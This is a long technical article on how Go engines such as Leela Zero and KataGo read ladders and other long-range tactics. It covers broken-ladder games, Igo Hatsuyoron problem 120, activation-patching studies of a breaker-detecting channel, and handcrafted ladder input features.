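3. **Moves 75–92.** Black resumes the chase, and White's running stones reach the breaker. This would normally give them at least three liberties. They get only two, because Black has stones at (12,7) and (11,8).
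4. **Moves 93–96.** Black gives two more ataris, at (10,6) and (12,6). The second also takes a liberty from the White stones on the right. The running stones get out at (11,5).
5. **Move 97.** Black plays (13,9), and the five White stones on the right are in atari.

```
14   X  X  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
13   O  O  X  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
12   X  O  O  X  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
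11   .  X  O  O  X  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
10   .  .  X  O  O  X  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
 9   .  .  .  X  O  O  X  .  .  X  .  X  .
 8   .  .  .  .  X  O  O  X  .  O  X  .  X
 7   .  .  .  .  .  X  O  O  X  O  X  X  O
 6   .  .  .  .  .  .  X  O  X  O  O  O  X
 5   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  O  X  X  X  X  O
 4   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  O  .  .  O
     4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11 12 13 14 15 16
```

White can extend only to (12,8), which leaves the group with a single liberty at (12,9). Without Black's ladder stone at (11,8), the group would have a second liberty. The chase failed to capture the running stones, but the wall it formed captures this group, and the corner stones that had looked dead are alive again. White resigned at move 211.

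In *Broken ladder games* (2021), a forum thread that Wu started, MikeKyle argued that the usual description of the game is slightly off. Black had forcing moves on the right that could make the ladder work, so White had simply misread it by running. Wu checked this with KataGo by trying those forcing moves at different stages:

| When Black plays the forcing moves | White's best answer | Result |
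|---|---|---|
| Before starting the ladder | Give up the ladder stone and take the centre | White is well ahead |
| After White has run once | The same | A reasonable game for White |
| After White has run twice | A clever atari at (10,8) that saves the right side and still breaks the ladder | Black leads by about 2.5 points |

Wu agreed that White should never have run. But once White had run twice, Black's best plan by far was to keep chasing, as Lee did. KataGo differed from Lee only on timing, preferring to play (12,7) when about eight White stones were in the ladder rather than four. Wu called this tentative.

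ELF OpenGo's evaluations, which Spight posted in the thread, also show the mistakes as White's. Running on move 68 lowered White's winning chances by 37 percentage points, and White's previous move had already lowered them by 21.5. The figures don't show whether ELF predicted that Black would chase all the way. In another old game that Spight suggested as a broken-ladder example, ELF rated the human's move 10.5 points above its own first choice, so its search had underestimated at least one such move.

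The relevant White stones on the right are 9 to 11 columns from Black's first atari, well within reach of a 20-block network. The calculation is harder, because the reward comes 30 moves after that atari and Black has to choose when to interrupt the chase. These positions are also rare. John Fairbairn posted an encyclopedia article in Wu's thread that lists ten games in which a player deliberately chased a broken ladder. The oldest is from about 1740, and two of the ten attempts were flawed. lightvector estimated that ordinary ladder situations are at least 100 times more common. He accepted weaker play in the rare ones as a drawback of giving KataGo ladder features, which make it less likely to search ladders marked as failing.

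Wu also tested whether the network couldn't learn these chases or self-play didn't produce them. At the start of KataGo's next major training run, Wu added a few positions where chasing a broken ladder is correct, including Lee's. By January 2021 the latest network did much better on them, although it hadn't fully learned some. It also seemed to do better on new positions of the same kind. Wu gave no success rates, but if the improvement on new positions is real, a shortage of examples was a large part of the problem.

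### Igo Hatsuyoron problem 120

Inoue Dosetsu Inseki, the strongest recognised player in Japan, compiled the problem collection *Igo Hatsuyoron* in 1713. Its 120th problem fills most of the board, and many players consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed. People have studied it for years and published books about it without settling who wins.

The problem centres on a *capturing race*, in which opposing groups can survive only by capturing each other first. One side has more than a dozen stones in atari. Capturing them too early loses the larger race, although it looks obviously right because those stones separate the opponent's groups. Go players call this formation a *hanezeki*. Both sides have to play around it while other fights develop, and early choices can have effects 100 moves later.

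Engines trained on ordinary games, including KataGo, failed almost completely on this problem. In a post for the trading firm Jane Street, Wu explained that the unusual shapes made the engines miss key moves, and that the races were so precise that general knowledge of Go wasn't enough. In the later interview with Go Magic, Wu described an engine with only normal training as basically hopeless on it. In ordinary play, the opponent can capture a large group in atari, and the network has almost no examples of the exception.

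In 2019 Wu trained KataGo on the problem for one week, using 28 GPUs and starting from the final network of its 19-day run. The self-play method was nearly the same as before, but the games began from different positions:

| Starting position | Share of self-play games |
|---|---|
| The problem itself | About 12% |
| Later positions from human solutions and KataGo's own lines | About 58% |
| Ordinary games | 30% |

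For the later positions, Wu made each stage of the solution about equally likely to be picked. Choosing uniformly among all known positions would have yielded mostly finished fights, since the variations multiply with every move. KataGo received no human judgments about the best move or the result. Wu also kept adjusting White's bonus points to match KataGo's current estimate of a fair value, so that a difference of one point could decide a game.

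KataGo repeatedly rediscovered human variations and changed which one it rated best. It found one of the strangest moves in the accepted solution only in the last few days. By the end it responded to differences of a single liberty in the main fights and had found apparent mistakes in human side variations. It also proposed three new moves in the main line. The best human solution had Black winning by 3 points, but with the new moves KataGo favoured White by 1 or 2.

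In some lines, the network still needed tens of thousands of visits to settle on the right move, and its evaluations were sometimes far off. Volunteers continued the training and analysis for months. By February 2022, according to Wu's interviewer, about eleven months of training had produced a main line of 205 moves, with White winning by one point. Wu thinks that, for a time, people and KataGo together analysed the problem slightly better than either could alone.

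The same kind of network learned much of the problem when trained on different games, so the engine's initial failure wasn't due to a fixed limit of its architecture. But this was one informal run on one board, and the network may have learned facts about these particular groups that wouldn't help it in another large fight. Wu left open whether a more general remedy exists.

### Distance, calculation and rarity

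| Tactic | Distant information | Calculation | Frequency in ordinary games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ladder | Which stones lie on the path, and which comes first | Up to about 60 moves, nearly all forced | Common |
| Atari on a long group | Liberties anywhere along the chain | One or two moves | Uncommon |
| Broken ladder worth chasing | The path, and the weakness of a group at the far end | 30 moves in Lee's game, with choices about timing | At least 100 times rarer than ordinary ladders |
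| Problem 120 | Liberties of several huge groups | Up to about 200 moves, with many branches | The central formation almost never occurs |

Long groups are the clearest case of a distance problem because the search has so little to calculate. Distance is still not the only difficulty, since a network sees fewer 31-stone groups than 3-stone groups. Problem 120 combines all three difficulties, so an engine's failure on it is weak evidence about any one of them.

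Plain ladders are common, so unlike the hanezeki, they can't have been missing from an engine's training. Lee's ladder has the same long path but also involves a trade. An engine can correctly read that the running stones escape and still choose the wrong move because it overlooks what the chasing player gains elsewhere.

Distance matters less for groups that close into a ring. Wu suggests in *Ars Technica article about go* that networks learn to follow a group in every direction and add up its eyes or liberties until the group ends, which works in more than 99.9% of natural positions. A large ring has no end, so the network would count the same liberties repeatedly.

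### What one position can prove

A single position can refute the claim that an engine reads every ladder. Like the game reports on Leela Zero, it can't show how often mistakes happen, because people post positions where something went wrong. In *Go Lives*, Lantz interviewed the Go teacher Nate Morse in 2026 about KataGo's match with the top professional Shin Jinseo. Morse said that KataGo's community looks for positions the engine misreads, usually very complicated ones, in order to train it on them. These positions are useful for training, but they can't be used to estimate KataGo's average accuracy.

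A single position also rarely shows what caused an error. In *Is it so hard for LZ to understand this?*, Leela Zero's network 203 put its winning chances as high as 90% while overlooking the danger of filling its own liberty, even with 10,000 visits. The error resembles those with large groups, but distance may not be involved. Spight treated it as a local situation that the network had never encountered in training or had always misplayed.

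The result may not carry over to another network either. *KataGo Ladder Blindness* (2021) describes a broken ladder that KataGo's newer networks kept entering despite many visits, detecting too late that it didn't work. The final 40-block network of an earlier training run had no trouble with it. Testing only one of these networks would have suggested either that KataGo couldn't read such a ladder or that it had solved the problem.

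Engine evaluations need similar care when they are used to judge what is correct. Spight gave an example from a 1932 game in which ELF, after 610 visits, estimated that a move lost 5 percentage points in win rate. Evaluations of the following positions, with many more visits, put the loss at 13 or 14 points. A short program can check a plain ladder exactly, but the judgments about the best timing in Lee's game and the result of problem 120 both rest on KataGo's analysis.

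A series of related positions would give better evidence of the cause than a single position. For the long group described earlier, a researcher could shorten both arms one point at a time while keeping one liberty at each end. If the errors occur because the network has too few layers, a 20-block network should start to fail at a shorter length than a 40-block network trained on the same games. If they occur because long groups are rare in the training games, adding more such groups should remove the errors in both networks without any new layers.

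## Inside Leela Zero: where the network registers a ladder breaker

Games and test positions show which moves an engine chooses, but not where in its calculation a ladder error arises. To find that, researchers have to examine the network's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes, and work out which of them depend on a distant stone.

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, looked for ladders inside ELF OpenGo's network and a weaker one trained on human games. They used probes, small predictors trained on a frozen network's activations, to detect cuts, eyes, walls and ladders at every layer, on boards from 9,524 annotated games. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, scores for these four patterns averaged 0.98 in ELF OpenGo and 0.96 in the other network. Ladders had by far the lowest scores in both, which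 Tomlin and colleagues connect with the trouble engines have playing them.

But their definition of a ladder covers any move that extends a group from one liberty to exactly two, except at the edge of the board, so a network can identify these moves without any information about distant stones. In the ladder that starts at (4,4), White's first running move to (5,4) counts as a ladder whether or not there is a breaker at (16,16). The low scores suggest that running moves are harder to detect than walls or cuts, but they can't show whether either network registers the breaker.

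A probe can also find information that the network doesn't use. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives an example from a language model trained on a board game. Probes identified whose turn it was with perfect accuracy from the model's middle layers, but the activations that most clearly encoded this didn't by themselves determine the move.

Haoxing Du's 2023 study of Leela Zero, *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, avoids both problems. Du used boards that differed only in the ladder breaker, and changed the network's activations to see which ones affected its move.

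### Fifty pairs of boards

Du studied a Leela Zero network with 40 residual blocks and 256 channels, without search. KataGo was stronger, but it receives ladder information as an input, so there would have been little to discover.

The two boards in each of the 50 pairs show the same ladder, already under way, with Black attacking and about to move. One board also has a single White stone, the breaker, on the path ahead. The locations of the ladder and breaker vary from pair to pair, but every ladder runs from the upper right to the lower left. Du recorded the probability the policy gave to Black's next move in the ladder.

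The average logarithm of that probability was −0.925 without a breaker and −3.375 with one. These correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 39.7% and 3.4%, so the breaker made the move about twelve times less likely. A few very low values can pull a geometric mean down sharply, and we can't tell from these averages how many of the 50 pairs the network got right.

The 40-block network in xela's forum test might only have learned which corners favour a ladder. Du's paired boards address that doubt because a single stone changed the answer.

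When a test adds a stone, a network could still do well simply by lowering the probability of a ladder move whenever there is an enemy stone somewhere in that direction, even outside the path. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* avoids this problem by using pairs of boards that differ by moving one piece rather than adding one. The equivalent in Go would compare a breaker at (12,14) with the same stone at (12,15), just off the path of the ladder from (4,4).

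### How activation patching works

Du's main technique was *activation patching*, which replaces some of the activations from one input with those from another. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of methods for studying neural networks, describes the technique and notes that researchers have questioned how faithfully such interventions explain a model's behaviour. With a pair of ladder boards, it works like this:

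1. Run the network on the board with the breaker and save its activations.
2. Run it on the board without the breaker, but overwrite a chosen set of activations with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers calculate as usual, and record the log probability of the ladder move.

If the replaced numbers carry the information about the breaker, the probability of the ladder move drops even though there is no breaker on the board. Du measured the size of the drop as

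effect = (L_patched − L_without) / (L_with − L_without)

where each L is a log probability of the ladder move: after patching, on the board without the breaker, and on the board with it. An effect of 0% means that the patch changed nothing, and 100% means that it had the same result as adding the breaker.

With Du's averages, the denominator is −3.375 − (−0.925) = −2.45. A patch that lowered the log probability to −2.15 would change it by −1.225, an effect of 50%. The probability would then be 11.6%.

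The logarithm affects this result. In ordinary probabilities, the same patch would cover 77% of the distance from 39.7% to 3.4%. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which applies patching to language models reading computer code, warns that results can depend on the measure, on how the inputs differ, and on how much of the network the patch replaces.

### One channel out of 256

Du first patched each channel through the whole network. The effect was below 1% for 104 of the 256 channels, so a large part of the network has little to do with ladder breakers. The other 152 channels had a larger effect.

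A variant called *path patching*, which changes only what one layer passes along a chosen route through the network, narrowed this down. Du numbered the 40 residual blocks as layers 0 to 39. Layers before layer 10 had essentially no direct effect on the policy, but the first five or so had a very large effect through later layers. These early layers seemed to be computing something that the rest of the network used.

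Most of that effect passed through one channel, number 118. The table's last column applies each effect to Du's average log probabilities.

| Activations replaced | Effect | Probability of the ladder move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 39.7% |
| Channel 244, layers 0–4 | 15.7% | 27.0% |
| Channel 118, layers 0–4 | 79.9% | 5.6% |
| All | 100% | 3.4% |

Channel 244 had the second-largest effect of any channel in these layers. Patching channel 118 makes the network rate the ladder move almost as low as if the breaker were there. The patch replaces 5 × 19 × 19 = 1,805 numbers, about one in 2,000 of those the 40 blocks pass on.

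Channel 118 can reasonably be treated as the same feature in all five layers because each residual block adds its result to its input, so a channel tends to keep its meaning from one block to the next. Du checked this by feeding activations from intermediate layers directly into the policy output. The most likely moves already stood out at layer 10, but the full output didn't closely match the final policy until after layer 30.

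A reader pointed out under the post that some patches could have negative effects, in which case the positive ones would add up to more than 100%, so the 79.9% isn't a share of a fixed total. Du did find late layers that had the opposite effect, and suggested that they might keep the network from becoming overconfident.

Du also patched in only one direction, from the board with the breaker to the board without it. The result shows that channel 118 is nearly enough to make the network reject the ladder move, but not that the channel is necessary. Testing that would mean patching the channel's values from the board without the breaker into the run with it, and checking whether the ladder move's probability recovered. If it stayed low, other channels would be carrying the same information.

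### How early the signal appears

Information can travel two points per residual block. On one of Du's example boards, the breaker is too far away to affect the ladder move in fewer than four blocks. By the fifth block (layer 4, counting from zero), channel 118 looks drastically different on the two boards. Du concluded that the network works out the ladder almost as soon as its receptive field allows. lightvector's small networks, trained directly on ladder labels, also passed information across the board at close to the maximum speed.

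The first five blocks can't cover every ladder, however, because together with the convolution before them they reach only 1 + 10 = 11 points. The breaker at (16,16) is 12 points from Black's first atari at (4,5), so in that ladder the signal couldn't reach the atari before the sixth block.

The patch also replaced channel 118 at every point on the board, including those right beside the breaker. Some of the 79.9% could therefore come from a signal that had not yet reached the ladder at layer 4 and that later layers carried there. Patching only the points near the ladder would show how much of the signal had already arrived.

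Even with that uncertainty, the result suggests that medium-sized networks probably don't misread ladders because they have too few layers. If the 40-block network can detect a breaker within its first few blocks, a 20-block network has plenty of depth to do the same. Yet the 20-block network in *How LZ reads out ladders* gave the ladder move almost the same probability whether or not the ladder worked. Either its training never produced a usable breaker signal, or its later layers did not use that signal.

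Du's formula can't distinguish between these two possibilities, because it divides by the difference the breaker makes to the ladder move. When the network responds almost identically to both boards, that difference is close to zero. A researcher would first have to look for channels that respond to the breaker, then test whether strengthening them changes the move. Du proposed the related project of examining smaller networks and earlier stages of Leela Zero's training to find when the ability appeared.

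### A breaker signal that doesn't need a ladder

Du called channel 118 a breaker indicator because it doesn't detect the ladder itself. When Du moved one of Black's stones so that there was no longer a ladder on the board, the policy changed completely, but the channel's activations stayed nearly identical. Some other part of the network has to detect the ladder and combine that with the breaker signal, and Du didn't identify that part.

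One would expect this if information about breakers spreads along the diagonals until it reaches a ladder. The simplified copying rule described earlier works the same way with or without a ladder, so the network can apply it to the whole board before it locates the ladders.

But other rules would produce the same result. Channel 118 might respond to any White stone toward the lower left, regardless of what lies in between. A board with an attacker's stone between the ladder and the breaker would distinguish these explanations, because the chase would end in capture before reaching the breaker. If the network follows the copying rule, the signal should stop at the attacker's stone. Du reported no such boards and used only the simplest kind of breaker, a single stone on the path.

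Du did try to trace how the channel gets its values. The search found 154 combinations of a layer and a channel that seemed important:

| Layer | Important channels, out of 256 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41 |
| 1 | 58 |
| 2 | 37 |
| 3 | 18 |

Together they produced an effect of 31.5%, about two fifths of the 79.9% from patching channel 118 itself. So a list containing 15% of the channels in those four layers leaves out most of what forms the signal. Du's study locates the breaker information well but doesn't explain how the network calculates it.

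The other three ladder directions appear to have their own breaker indicators. Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman, who worked on this part of the project, found a similar channel for each direction, also early in the network and with a large effect. The network performs about equally well in all four directions but uses separate mechanisms for them, as expected of a convolutional network.

Other parts of the network are lopsided too. Du found that it uses the top row of the board to store information about passing, and predicted from the weights that it would give passing a higher probability in one of a position's four rotations than in the other three. The probability turned out to be two to three times as high. The prediction wasn't about ladders, but it is a good sign for the general approach, because Du derived a new fact about the network's behaviour from its internals.

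### A general method or a set of shortcuts?

Some of the evidence suggests that the network uses a general method rather than memorised whole-board positions. Memorisation wouldn't explain why the breaker effect held on average across different locations, or why most of it passed through one channel instead of a different one for each familiar position.

Du used only two *starting lengths* (how far the ladder had already run when the network saw it). The network judged ladders much less accurately when they had just begun or had already run for longer. A player who understands ladders wouldn't have this problem, because the stones already played don't change the path ahead. Du attributes the errors on longer ladders to a lack of examples in the training games, since players hardly ever play a ladder out.

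Facebook AI suggested that ELF OpenGo has to learn each ladder length separately, meaning the length of the whole ladder. Du varied how much of the ladder was already on the board, so this result doesn't directly support that suggestion. The failures might not involve the breaker signal. Channel 118 responds without a ladder, so it may work at every starting length, while the part of the network that recognises ladders handles only the common shapes. Measuring channel 118 on the boards that Du left out would settle this and show whether breaker detection is the part of the method that generalises.

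Du concluded that Leela Zero reads ladders with simple heuristics and doesn't search internally. The case against internal search is strong. A ladder with a breaker eight diagonal points away takes about 32 moves, but the network has only 11 convolutions up to the end of layer 4. If each move needed at least one convolution, the network couldn't finish playing out the ladder by then. Du noticed channels whose activations looked like a ladder being played out, but patching showed that they had no causal role in the decision.

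The method can still be reliable without search. People also check the diagonals for stones instead of imagining every move, and an accurate version of that check gets every plain ladder right. Du's boards are a weak test of how accurate the network's check is. In the LZ-195 game, for example, White's cut at (7,2) would have made the breaker useless, so a signal that only registers a stone on the path would be wrong there.

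In a comment on the post, Wu raised doubts about liberty counting that make unreliable shortcuts seem likely for ladders too. Wu had also tried four independently trained engines, and all of them misjudged ring-shaped groups in the same way, so this kind of failure isn't an accident of one training run. But ladders are much more common than large rings, so training has more opportunity to correct a bad rule. Wu's comment is a reason to test the network on unusual breakers, but it doesn't show how well the network would handle them.

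Nobody seems to have repeated Du's ladder experiments on another Go network, and the closest later work is about chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied a network from Leela Zero's chess counterpart, also without search, using puzzles it solved correctly that are hard to judge without considering future moves. Patching the squares where later moves would land had an unusually large effect on the first move, so the network was using information about those later moves. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extended the finding to positions up to seven moves ahead.

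This is consistent with Du, since a network could look ahead in one kind of position and use a shortcut in another. The chess networks are transformers, which can link distant squares in a single layer, and a chess puzzle has no repeating pattern that would let a network skip the intermediate moves. Seven moves is also much shorter than a long ladder.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that a chess network's learned preferences can override its look-ahead, so it may play the wrong move even when the look-ahead is working. A similar override could also cause ladder errors in Go if the early layers register a breaker correctly but the later layers still favour an atari that usually works in that shape. LZ-195 played a broken ladder with the breaker only seven points away, close enough for the signal to arrive within the first three blocks. The mistake may have come from how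 the other 37 blocks processed that signal.

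## Giving the network the answer: ladder features from AlphaGo to KataGo

Leela Zero's 40-block network had to develop its own signal for ladder breakers during training. A short program can read plain ladders exactly, so a programmer can instead supply the result on one of the network's input grids, called a *ladder feature*. Only some of the first deep networks for Go included one.

### From one ladder input to none

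In December 2014, two groups published deep convolutional networks that predicted the moves of strong human players. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, gave their network 36 input grids, including one that marked the points where a move would capture something in a ladder. They reported that this grid helped slightly and that their results would have been similar without it. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, gave their network no ladder input, only the stones, their liberties, the edge of the board and any point forbidden by the ko rule. Their network won 86% of its games against the older program GNU Go, while Maddison and colleagues' network won 97%. The latter network was also larger, so the gap is weak evidence of the ladder input's effect.

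Facebook's engine Darkforest followed in 2015, also without a ladder input. Tian and Zhu (2015) report in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* that it occasionally lost games to ladders. They blamed the rarity of ladders in actual games and added a separate search module to handle them. Ladders are often possible, but strong players seldom play them out. Tian later led the work on ELF OpenGo, which had to learn ladders from self-play.

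AlphaGo's policy network had 48 input grids, two of them for ladders. One marked moves that capture in a ladder, and the other marked moves that escape from one. In the 2016 paper, Silver and colleagues also trained networks on the first 4, 12 or 20 grids and tested them against the full version, with no search on either side:

| Input grids | What the larger set adds | Human moves predicted | Games won against the full version |
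|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Stones and a constant | 47.6% | 25% |
| 12 | How recently each stone was played | 54.7% | 30% |
| 20 | Liberties | 54.7% | 38% |
| 48 | Captures, liberties after a move, ladders and a few others | 55.4% | 50% |

The last 28 grids clearly help, but 24 of them describe captures and liberties after a move, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gain came from the two ladder grids.

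In *Combining tactical search and deep learning in the game of Go*, Cazenave addressed ladder errors in the program Golois by changing the network's output rather than its inputs. Golois played at about the level of a strong club player without search, but it missed a seven-move ladder that captured five of its stones, and in another game it kept running in a ladder it had already lost. If a move captured or saved more than four stones in a ladder, Cazenave's code raised the move's score by the number of stones. The code lowered the score of any move that added stones to a lost ladder.

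This rescued some games but occasionally wasted a move, because the biggest ladder isn't always the most important thing on the board. A ladder feature is more flexible because the network can learn when to ignore it. Cazenave proposed also giving networks the results of other tactical searches, such as whether a group can live.

DeepMind went the other way in 2017 and dropped the ladder inputs from AlphaGo Zero. They returned two years later in KataGo.

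### How the code reads a ladder

Wu used ladder features in experiments before KataGo. The file *model.py* from those experiments goes through the board, checks each group with one or two liberties, and stores the result so that it reads each group only once. The first part of the pseudocode below follows that file. The two routines after it follow Cazenave's published version, which uses the rules Wu described for reading ladders.

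```
For each group with 1 or 2 liberties, on a copy of the board:
    1 liberty:   the group is caught if DEFENDER TO MOVE
                 returns "captured"
    2 liberties: let the attacker play on each liberty in turn
                 a move catches the group if DEFENDER TO MOVE
                 then returns "captured"
                 the group is caught if at least one move does

ATTACKER TO MOVE
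    3 or more liberties: return "escaped"
    1 liberty:           return "captured"
    2 liberties:         try an atari on each liberty
                         if DEFENDER TO MOVE returns "captured"
                         after either one, return "captured"
                         otherwise return "escaped"

DEFENDER TO MOVE
    2 or more liberties: return "escaped"
    1 liberty:           try extending onto it, and try capturing
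                         any neighbouring group that is in atari
                         if ATTACKER TO MOVE returns "escaped"
                         after any of these, return "escaped"
                         otherwise return "captured"
```

Here is a small ladder in the upper right corner, with X for Black and O for White:

```
19   .  .  .  .  .  .
18   .  .  .  .  .  .
17   .  .  X  O  .  .
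16   .  .  .  X  X  .
15   .  .  .  .  .  .
    14 15 16 17 18 19
```

White's stone at (17,17) has two liberties, so the code tries a Black move on each. Neither side can capture anything along the way, so White has only one possible extension each time.

| Black's atari | White extends to | White's liberties | What the code does |
|---|---|---|---|
| (18,17) | (17,18) | 3 | Records an escape and takes both moves back |
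| (17,18) | (18,17) | 2 | Continues |
| (19,17) | (18,18) | 2 | Continues |
| (18,19) | (19,18) | 1 | Records a capture |

After eight trial moves, the code has found that (17,18) catches the stone and (18,17) doesn't. If White has a stone at (18,18), both ataris fail immediately, because White's extension connects to that stone and gains at least three liberties.

The capture rule matters for breakers on the outer edge of a ladder's path, such as the White stone at (12,14) in the long ladder from (4,4). White escapes there by capturing, so a ladder-reading program that tried only extensions would misread the ladder.

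Cazenave's version stops after 100 moves or 1,000 positions and treats the stones as safe. That is enough for the 59-move ladder from (4,4) if the search doesn't branch much. But Wu estimated that a ladder across the whole board takes a few hundred to a few thousand positions to read, so the limit could cause some working ladders to be misread as escapes. GNU Go's manual describes the same imbalance in its broader capture reader. A "captured" result is usually reliable, but "defended" may only mean that the program stopped searching.

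### KataGo's four ladder channels

Wu gave KataGo 18 grids of yes-or-no inputs, four of which concern ladders. The table shows what these four contain in the corner position with Black to play, assuming the stones have been there for several moves. In the last column, White has just added the breaker at (18,18).

| Channel | No breaker | White has just played (18,18) |
|---|---|---|
| Stones a ladder can capture now | (17,17) | none |
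| The same, one turn ago | (17,17) | (17,17) |
| The same, two turns ago | (17,17) | (17,17) |
| Moves that catch an opponent's group in a ladder | (17,18) | none |

With the older boards, the network can detect that the latest move has changed a ladder's result. In the last column, the stone at (17,17) appears in the previous grid but not the current one, so White's last move must have broken the ladder.

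The first three channels mark stones of both colours. In Wu's earlier code, a group with two liberties is marked if the attacker could catch it by moving next, even when it is the defender's turn. A group in atari is marked only if it can't escape even when the defender moves next. The lack of a mark on a player's own stones in atari therefore shows that they can escape. AlphaGo had a separate grid for escaping moves, whereas KataGo marks only the moves that catch an opponent.

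With these inputs, the network no longer has to connect distant points to judge a plain ladder. In the ladder from (4,4), the inputs mark the move (4,5) on the open board but not if White has a stone at (16,16). The network therefore has the information at the point where Black has to decide, without having to carry it across 12 points. The code also reruns for every new position the network evaluates during a search, so an exchange in a far corner doesn't make the network misread the same ladder in the new branch.

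KataGo still had ladder inputs in 2023, when Haoxing Du chose to study Leela Zero instead partly for that reason.

### What the ablation measured

An *ablation* removes one component from a system to measure what gets worse. Wu did several shorter training runs of about two days each, each leaving out a different component, and rated the resulting networks using about 147,000 games. The last column shows how much more training each run needed to match the full version's strength.

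| Left out | Elo after about two days | Training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,329 | 1.00 times |
| Go-specific inputs and passing rules | 1,168 | 1.55 times |
| Global pooling | 1,153 | 1.60 times |
| Predictions of the score and of who owns each point | 1,139 | 1.65 times |

Neither the figure for Go-specific inputs nor the one for global pooling isolates the effect of ladders. The run without Go-specific inputs lost the four ladder channels together with the liberty counts, the marks for areas certain to be safe, and an input related to scoring. It also lost two small rules that help KataGo finish games efficiently. The drop of 161 points means the full version would win about 72% of games against it, but most of that drop could come from losing the liberty counts.

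The figure for global pooling is even less informative about ladders, because pooling mainly helps with whole-board questions such as ko fights.

The runs also lasted only two days. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late, so an engine without ladder features might gradually catch up over a longer run. Or its ladder mistakes could do more damage as the rest of its play improves. The figures don't show which would happen, and Wu described them all as approximate.

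A more direct test would remove only the four ladder channels. It should measure playing strength, accuracy on pairs of boards with working and broken ladders, and performance on positions where chasing a broken ladder is correct. The last measurement matters because ladder features are known to hurt performance in those positions.

### Common ladders against rare exceptions

Wu reported that the ladder inputs clearly helped. As far as Wu could tell, the engine never misread common ladders and was good at evaluating other tactics that depend on them. The inputs also made it weaker at positions like Lee Sedol's ladder game.

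The code's output is correct in these positions, because the chase doesn't capture the running stones. But in ordinary games, an atari that fails to capture a group is usually a bad move, so the network learns to give it a low probability.

A low policy probability can keep the search from finding a broken ladder that is worth playing because it gains something elsewhere. Suppose a move looks worse than the favourite by 0.4 on the scale from −1 to 1, and the engine uses 1,600 visits with an exploration constant of 1.5. If the policy gives the move 20%, it gets about 30 visits. If training with the ladder feature has lowered that to 0.5%, it gets at most one. When the policy doesn't distinguish working ladders from broken ones, the search wastes more visits on broken ladders but has more chances to find one worth playing.

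Wu accepted this drawback because such positions are rare, and it may not be permanent. After Wu added some of these positions to the training, KataGo got better at them while keeping its ladder inputs, so the network could learn when to disregard those inputs. Training can't correct Cazenave's rule for Golois in this way, because the rule changes the score in the same way whatever else is on the board.

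### What a plain ladder reader leaves out

The broken ladder in *KataGo Ladder Blindness* came from a game between KataGo and Leela Zero that the forum user sunshower posted in December 2021. KataGo's highest-rated 40-block network at the time still chose a losing move after more than 500,000 visits, because it expected the ladder to work a few moves later. Wu called the error a misreading of a deep ladder-breaking tactic, not exactly a blind spot, and offered to check whether the position would be useful for training.

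KataGo could make this mistake because its code reads only ladders that are already on the board. None of the channels mark a group that has three liberties now but will fall into a ladder after two more exchanges. The mark appears once the search reaches the later position, but the network makes its first judgement, which determines where the search goes, without it.

The code also searches very few moves, because it only lets the defender extend or capture. It therefore misses forcing moves elsewhere that put a breaker on the path. In the ladder from (4,4), White might be able to play a breaker at (16,16) that also threatens a Black corner group. Black could then finish the ladder or save the corner, but not both. Before White's move, the code marks the ladder as working, which is correct if Black captures immediately, but a longer plan that relies on the ladder could still fail.

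A plain ladder reader also limits the attacker's moves. It never tries the cut at (7,2) that would have rescued LZ-195's broken ladder, because the cut doesn't put the running stones in atari. The code's correct result for the immediate chase may be one reason KataGo gave the cut such a low probability.

Programmers can make the ladder reader broader, but it then takes longer to run. GNU Go's reader can keep trying to capture a group that has more than two liberties, and treats only groups with five liberties as always safe. If the reader also had to consider threats anywhere on the board, it would have to solve much the same problem as the engine's main search.

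The code can't fully explain the error in the 2021 position, though, since an earlier KataGo network read the same ladder correctly. Both networks presumably received the same kind of ladder inputs, so the difference more likely came from their training. sunshower wondered whether further training can introduce new blind spots, and this position suggests that it can.

### Should an engine have ladder code at all?

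Wu argues for ladder features on the grounds of efficiency. AlphaZero became superhuman without them, but KataGo learned noticeably faster with its Go-specific inputs. Wu also notes that these inputs account for only a small part of KataGo's advantage over earlier engines.

Ladder features add little human knowledge. The ladder reader computes its result from the rules of Go, and people don't label whether capturing the stones is a good idea. Training on expert moves departs much further from the zero approach, because the network then also learns to copy human judgement.

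The argument against ladder code is mainly about the engine's purpose. Silver and colleagues' AlphaGo Zero paper lists everything the program was given: the rules, the scoring method, and the board's grid structure and symmetries. It describes these as the things someone would have to replace for the program to learn a different game. A ladder reader would be another item on that list, and it would be useless in chess. Including one would also obscure whether self-play can discover ladders, which was one reason the Leela Zero project refused to add it.

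AlphaGo Zero, which had no handcrafted inputs, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same architecture and learning method but kept those inputs. The result proves that an engine can reach the highest level without ladder features. Master also started from human games and used fast games played to the end in its evaluations. Any of these differences could have weakened it, so the match doesn't show that ladder features do harm.

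Ladder features are worth having for someone who just wants a reliable Go engine. The code is short, and it reads plain ladders correctly in every corner and at every length within its search limits. The features are much weaker as a general remedy for long-range errors because each kind of tactic needs its own program. Ladder code doesn't help a network that miscounts the liberties of a large ring of stones, for example.

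### Exact answers beyond ladders

Recent programs can prove the answers to some harder tactical problems, which brings part of Cazenave's proposal closer. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, from December 2025, examines programs that determine whether a group can live. On 106 problems from a book by the professional Cho Chikun, the best solver proved 83 answers within five minutes each. An older method cited in the study had solved 11.

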